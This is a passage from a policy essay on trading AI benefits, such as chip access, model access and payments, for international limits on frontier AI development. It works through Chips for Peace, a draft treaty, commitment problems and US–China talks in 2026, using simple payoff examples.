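| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Less, because the owner can monitor it | Little |
| Data, training methods and skills | No | Yes | The most |
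| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Less, because the provider can filter requests | Little |
| A model to download | No | Yes, because users can remove its safeguards | Considerably |
| Yearly payments | Future payments only | Only if the money pays for AI development | Somewhat |
| Shares in AI companies | With difficulty | Very little | They bring income but little control |

The benefits that are easiest to withdraw tend to do the least for a recipient's independence. A company can cut off online access to a model within minutes, so a government that shares access can withdraw it as soon as the recipient breaks the agreement. But the government could also withdraw access during an unrelated dispute. Suppose access is worth 1 unit a year to a country, the disruption from a cut-off would do 4 units of harm, and the country expects a cut-off in one year out of ten. The offer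 is then worth only 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 units a year. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among five challenges for benefit sharing.

Another challenge is that countries may get the benefit from the market anyway. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If a country gets a net benefit of 0.8 from models that anyone can buy, and would get 1 from free access to a better model, the offer adds only 0.2.

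Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests intermediate options, such as sharing models one to three generations behind the leader's best, or narrow models for tasks such as healthcare. The provider could also filter the models' answers, monitor use and limit how many copies run at once. It could share computing power that recipients can use to run existing models but not to train new ones. Such limits reduce the danger, but most also make the offer less attractive.

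### Proposals that tie benefits to rules

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed an agreement that would start with the United States and its democratic allies and could admit most other states willing to follow its rules. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home so that it does not cause a catastrophe
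- to share its benefits, especially with members that would otherwise gain little
- to keep states outside the agreement from undercutting the other two commitments

The states that gain most from frontier AI would pay for the benefits. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what offer is fair, because earlier programmes, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disappointed many developing countries.

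International experts and other members would check how each state regulates its developers. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier hardware and software. The threat of losing access to chips would give states a reason to comply, because the United States and its allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

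Like the ozone treaty, this plan combines payments for states that join with a loss of trade for those that don't, so the shared benefits would not have to cover the whole cost of following the rules.

O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefits could let a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The plan works best where private companies do most frontier development, because a government may not regulate its own military projects strictly. It would be much less effective if China built an independent chip industry.

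*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also combines benefits with limits. It covers redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also covers what poorer countries need before they can use the benefits, which affects the price of an agreement. Free access to a medical model is worth little to a country whose clinics lack reliable electricity, so the giver may first have to pay for power lines, which it can't take back.

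The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its members keep using AI chips and develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

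Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join. But a state that can already buy chips would mainly get permission to keep what it has, in return for inspections. For such a state, the offer is closer to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions than to its Multilateral Fund. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, and economic sanctions for states that still refuse.

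The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Every state on the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve any transfer of such equipment, even between members. A stock of chips would give a state that left the treaty an advantage for a few years, but a chip industry would let it keep producing more.

### States far from the frontier

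Suppose two of the ten countries in the earlier example can build frontier AI and the other eight can't. A limit costs each of the eight 0.5 a year in regulation and lost business, but they have no competitive advantage to give up. If one of them gains 1 a year from its own restraint, it accepts the limit without payment. If it gains only 0.2, it needs a payment of 0.3. Paying all eight that amount would cost 2.4 a year.

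These countries resemble the ozone fund's recipients, and a similar incremental-cost rule could work for them. Experts could check the cost of a licensing office or inspectors' salaries. The income a country lost by turning away a data centre would be harder to estimate, because a government could exaggerate how many investors it had lost.

The restraint of states without frontier developers is still worth buying, because these states can host data centres for foreign companies or serve as smuggling routes for chips. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued a rule aimed at this problem. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips, because the US government sees a higher risk that the chips will end up in China. The rule also restricts Chinese companies'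 use of data centres in third countries. It relies on the threat of losing supplies and offers these countries no payment for business they may lose.

The payments needed could rise as more countries learn to build powerful systems. If a country comes close enough to the frontier to gain an advantage of 1 by going ahead, the payment it needs rises from 0.3 to 1.3. Justen points out that states might speed up their AI programmes to improve their bargaining position. A cut-off date like the ozone fund's would work for data centres but not for knowledge, because nobody can say when a country acquired it.

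### What a rival would want

A direct rival needs compensation for its competitive advantage as well. With the earlier values of a = 3, c = 0.5 and b = 1, the lowest payment it would accept is

a + c − b = 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5

a year, more than all eight of the other countries need together. The leader would also have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the restraint to last. Unlike the ozone fund's bill, this one would not shrink over time. A state that could build frontier AI this year can still build it next year, and if the advantage grows from 3 to 5, the price rises to 4.5.

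Money may be a poor way to persuade states to hold back on AI. Justen distinguishes between sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, and sharing power, which strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. Financial aid, monitored use of a model and a place on an ethics commission are benefits. Model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over the most important AI decisions are forms of power. The two can overlap, because a very large payment that the giver can't take back can also strengthen a rival.

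Justen suggests that the United States could use such offers either to reward states for joining a coalition on safe AI or to secure its own lead in AI, so that it had time for safety work. In the second case, it might give a competitor defensive technology if the competitor ended certain dangerous projects and promised not to steal model weights. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology.

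### Who would pay for the payment

A side payment can make both governments better off only if their agreement creates something to share. Suppose there are only two states, a leader and a rival, and whatever advantage one gains, the other loses. The leader keeps developing frontier AI and pays the rival to stop. The rival's restraint gives the leader an advantage of 3 and reduces the danger to the leader by 1, so the leader would pay up to 4 a year. The rival would accept 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 1.5 to share.

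The competitive advantage adds nothing to this surplus, because the leader gains 3 and the rival loses 3. The surplus is the value of the avoided danger, which is 1 to each state, minus the 0.5 that restraint costs. The table shows how the surplus changes with the danger.

| Value of the avoided danger to each state | Least the rival would accept | Most the leader would pay | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
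| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

No payment can satisfy both governments if they think the danger is small, but the rival needs little compensation if they think it is very large.

How much the leader loses also depends on the form of the payment. Military technology that improves the rival's position by 1 worsens the leader's by 1, but sharing new wealth can give the recipient more than the leader loses. For example, once a company has built a model that designs useful drugs, the leader might lose 0.1 by letting another country use it, while that country gains 1. In the first row of the table, the leader could offer such a model plus only 2.3 in money or power. It would then give up 2.4 in total instead of 3.3, and the agreement would have a surplus of 0.8.

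However, drug designs and cheap energy may not be worth enough to compensate a rival fully for holding back, and they may have little effect on a government that mainly fears military defeat. Security benefits could instead reduce the advantage at stake, as American protection did for Germany and Japan. If better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons lowered that advantage, a, from 3 to 1, the compensation the rival needs would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. But Justen warns that some defensive technology, such as better missile defence, could upset the balance that deters nuclear powers from attacking one another.

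The leader could also offer to hold back too. If both states hold back, each gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 a year. A state that goes ahead alone gets 4 in the first year, but nothing after that if the other resumes. Keeping the agreement is better if governments value next year's payoff at least five-eighths as much as this year's. The threat to resume is believable because a state that held back alone would lose 2.5 a year.

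In principle, two patient rivals that can watch each other may not need payments. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach and want the United States and China to stop together. The leader would have to give up its chance to pull further ahead. The approach also fails if a secret one-year head start gives a state a permanent advantage, because the other state's threat to resume would come too late.

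### Why a leader's promise weakens as its lead grows

Another difficulty with paying for one-sided restraint is that the leader moves ahead while the rival holds back, so the rival has less to threaten the leader with if the payments stop. Suppose the advantage the rival could win back by resuming falls by 1 with each year of restraint.

| Years the rival has held back | Advantage it could win back | Lowest payment that keeps it from resuming | What the leader would lose if it resumed |
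|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 1 |

The leader may sincerely promise 2.5 a year at the start. After two years, it would rather let the rival resume than keep paying that much, and it can offer 0.5 instead, knowing that the rival would do no better by refusing. After three years, it no longer needs to pay anything. The rival can foresee this, so it may refuse a promise it would otherwise accept.

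Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in 1995 that an expected shift in power can lead states to fight even when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off, because the rising state can't commit to respecting the settlement later. Justen raises the same danger for AI, since China might attack American data centres before the United States gained a decisive advantage.

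Governments normally make promises credible with ratified treaties, outside inspectors, a record of keeping their word and agreed penalties for breaking it. Justen thinks these tools may stop working late in the development of advanced AI, if AI makes the leading state so rich and secure that no penalty can hurt it. Other states may refuse to make agreements even before that happens, as soon as they believe it could. Justen doesn't offer a solution, but several arrangements could help before the leading state reaches that point.

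The leader could put money in escrow with a third party, which would hand it to the rival if the leader broke its promise. In the example, cutting the payment after two years saves the leader at least 2 a year, or 20 over ten years, so the deposit would have to be more than 20. But if AI makes the leader ten times richer, losing 20 will hurt it only about as much as losing 2 does today. The third party would also have to be somewhere the leader couldn't reach. Justen calls the idea speculative.

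Paying in instalments limits what either side can lose at one time, but the later payments fall due when the leader has the least reason to make them. The rival would therefore want most of the payment early and in a lasting form, such as power stations or chip factories. But the rival could also keep these if it broke the agreement itself.

China could halt its most advanced projects without dismantling them, so that it could restart them if the United States broke its word. This would protect China but give the United States less assurance, because China could restart the projects anyway, as North Korea did with the reactor it had frozen. If only China stopped, its protection would also weaken over time, because a project that restarts after two years is two years behind.

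Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China each a veto over decisions by the body that runs their proposed treaty. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve in writing any training run above 10^22 calculations. This joint control deals with the cause of the problem, because neither state's lead could grow much without the other's consent. But the leading state would have to share power from the start, and a government that expects to win the race has little reason to agree unless it fears the danger.

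### What governments have offered so far

Offers to poorer countries have mostly focused on development. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. That is about as much as the ozone fund had approved by 2013. The $3 billion was a target for voluntary contributions, and the proposal did not require recipients to accept limits on frontier AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which promotes wider access to AI through voluntary measures.

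The United States and China also compete for partners. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. CNAS (2025), an American security research group, had recommended offering other countries useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for their own frontier computing. It also supported data centres in the Gulf states, with safeguards to keep those states from overtaking the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested using chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either power.

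This competition makes it harder to attach conditions. Suppose China offers a country benefits worth 1 with no limits on AI, and the United States offers benefits worth 1.2 with limits that the country counts as a loss of 0.5. The American offer is then worth only 0.7, so the Chinese one is more attractive. O'Keefe foresaw that Chips for Peace would have to compete with Chinese offers that had fewer conditions. If the two powers agreed on common conditions, a recipient could no longer use one power's offer to avoid the other's conditions.

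Chips are the most obvious thing for the United States and China to bargain with. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. But Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by July 2026 an American trade official said very few had arrived, and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

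A state won't hold back on AI in exchange for a benefit it doesn't want. China wants its own chip industry, and every imported H200 chip takes a possible sale from a Chinese manufacturer. If a shipment would help Chinese AI developers less than it would set back the country's chip independence, the government does better to refuse it. Washington would then have to offer something else, such as chipmaking equipment, which is far harder to take back.

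The two governments have also begun to talk about AI directly:

- **May, Beijing.** President Trump and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The US trade representative said that the leaders had not discussed controls on chip exports.
- **September, Washington.** They agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.
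- **November, Shenzhen.** The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

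An incident channel is useful even to states that don't trust each other, because both lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. Setting one up is a benign problem, so neither side has to pay the other. A limit on frontier training would be much harder to agree on. Stan reports that Beijing has dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. If Chinese officials believe this and value the avoided danger at only 0.2, their price in the example rises from 2.5 to 3.3. They may also be playing down the danger to get better terms.

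Both sides use technology in their negotiations. Washington issued the November chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Reuters notes that Trump often takes or threatens such action before he meets Xi. China also had means of pressure. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the rule, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

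Chips, minerals and tariffs could all become side payments for restraint, since the leaders discuss them at the same summits as AI. But an analyst quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expects the two sides to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. Neither government has publicly offered the other a benefit in return for a limit on frontier AI. The H200 licences didn't require Chinese companies to train smaller models, and the November rule included no promise to restore access if they did.
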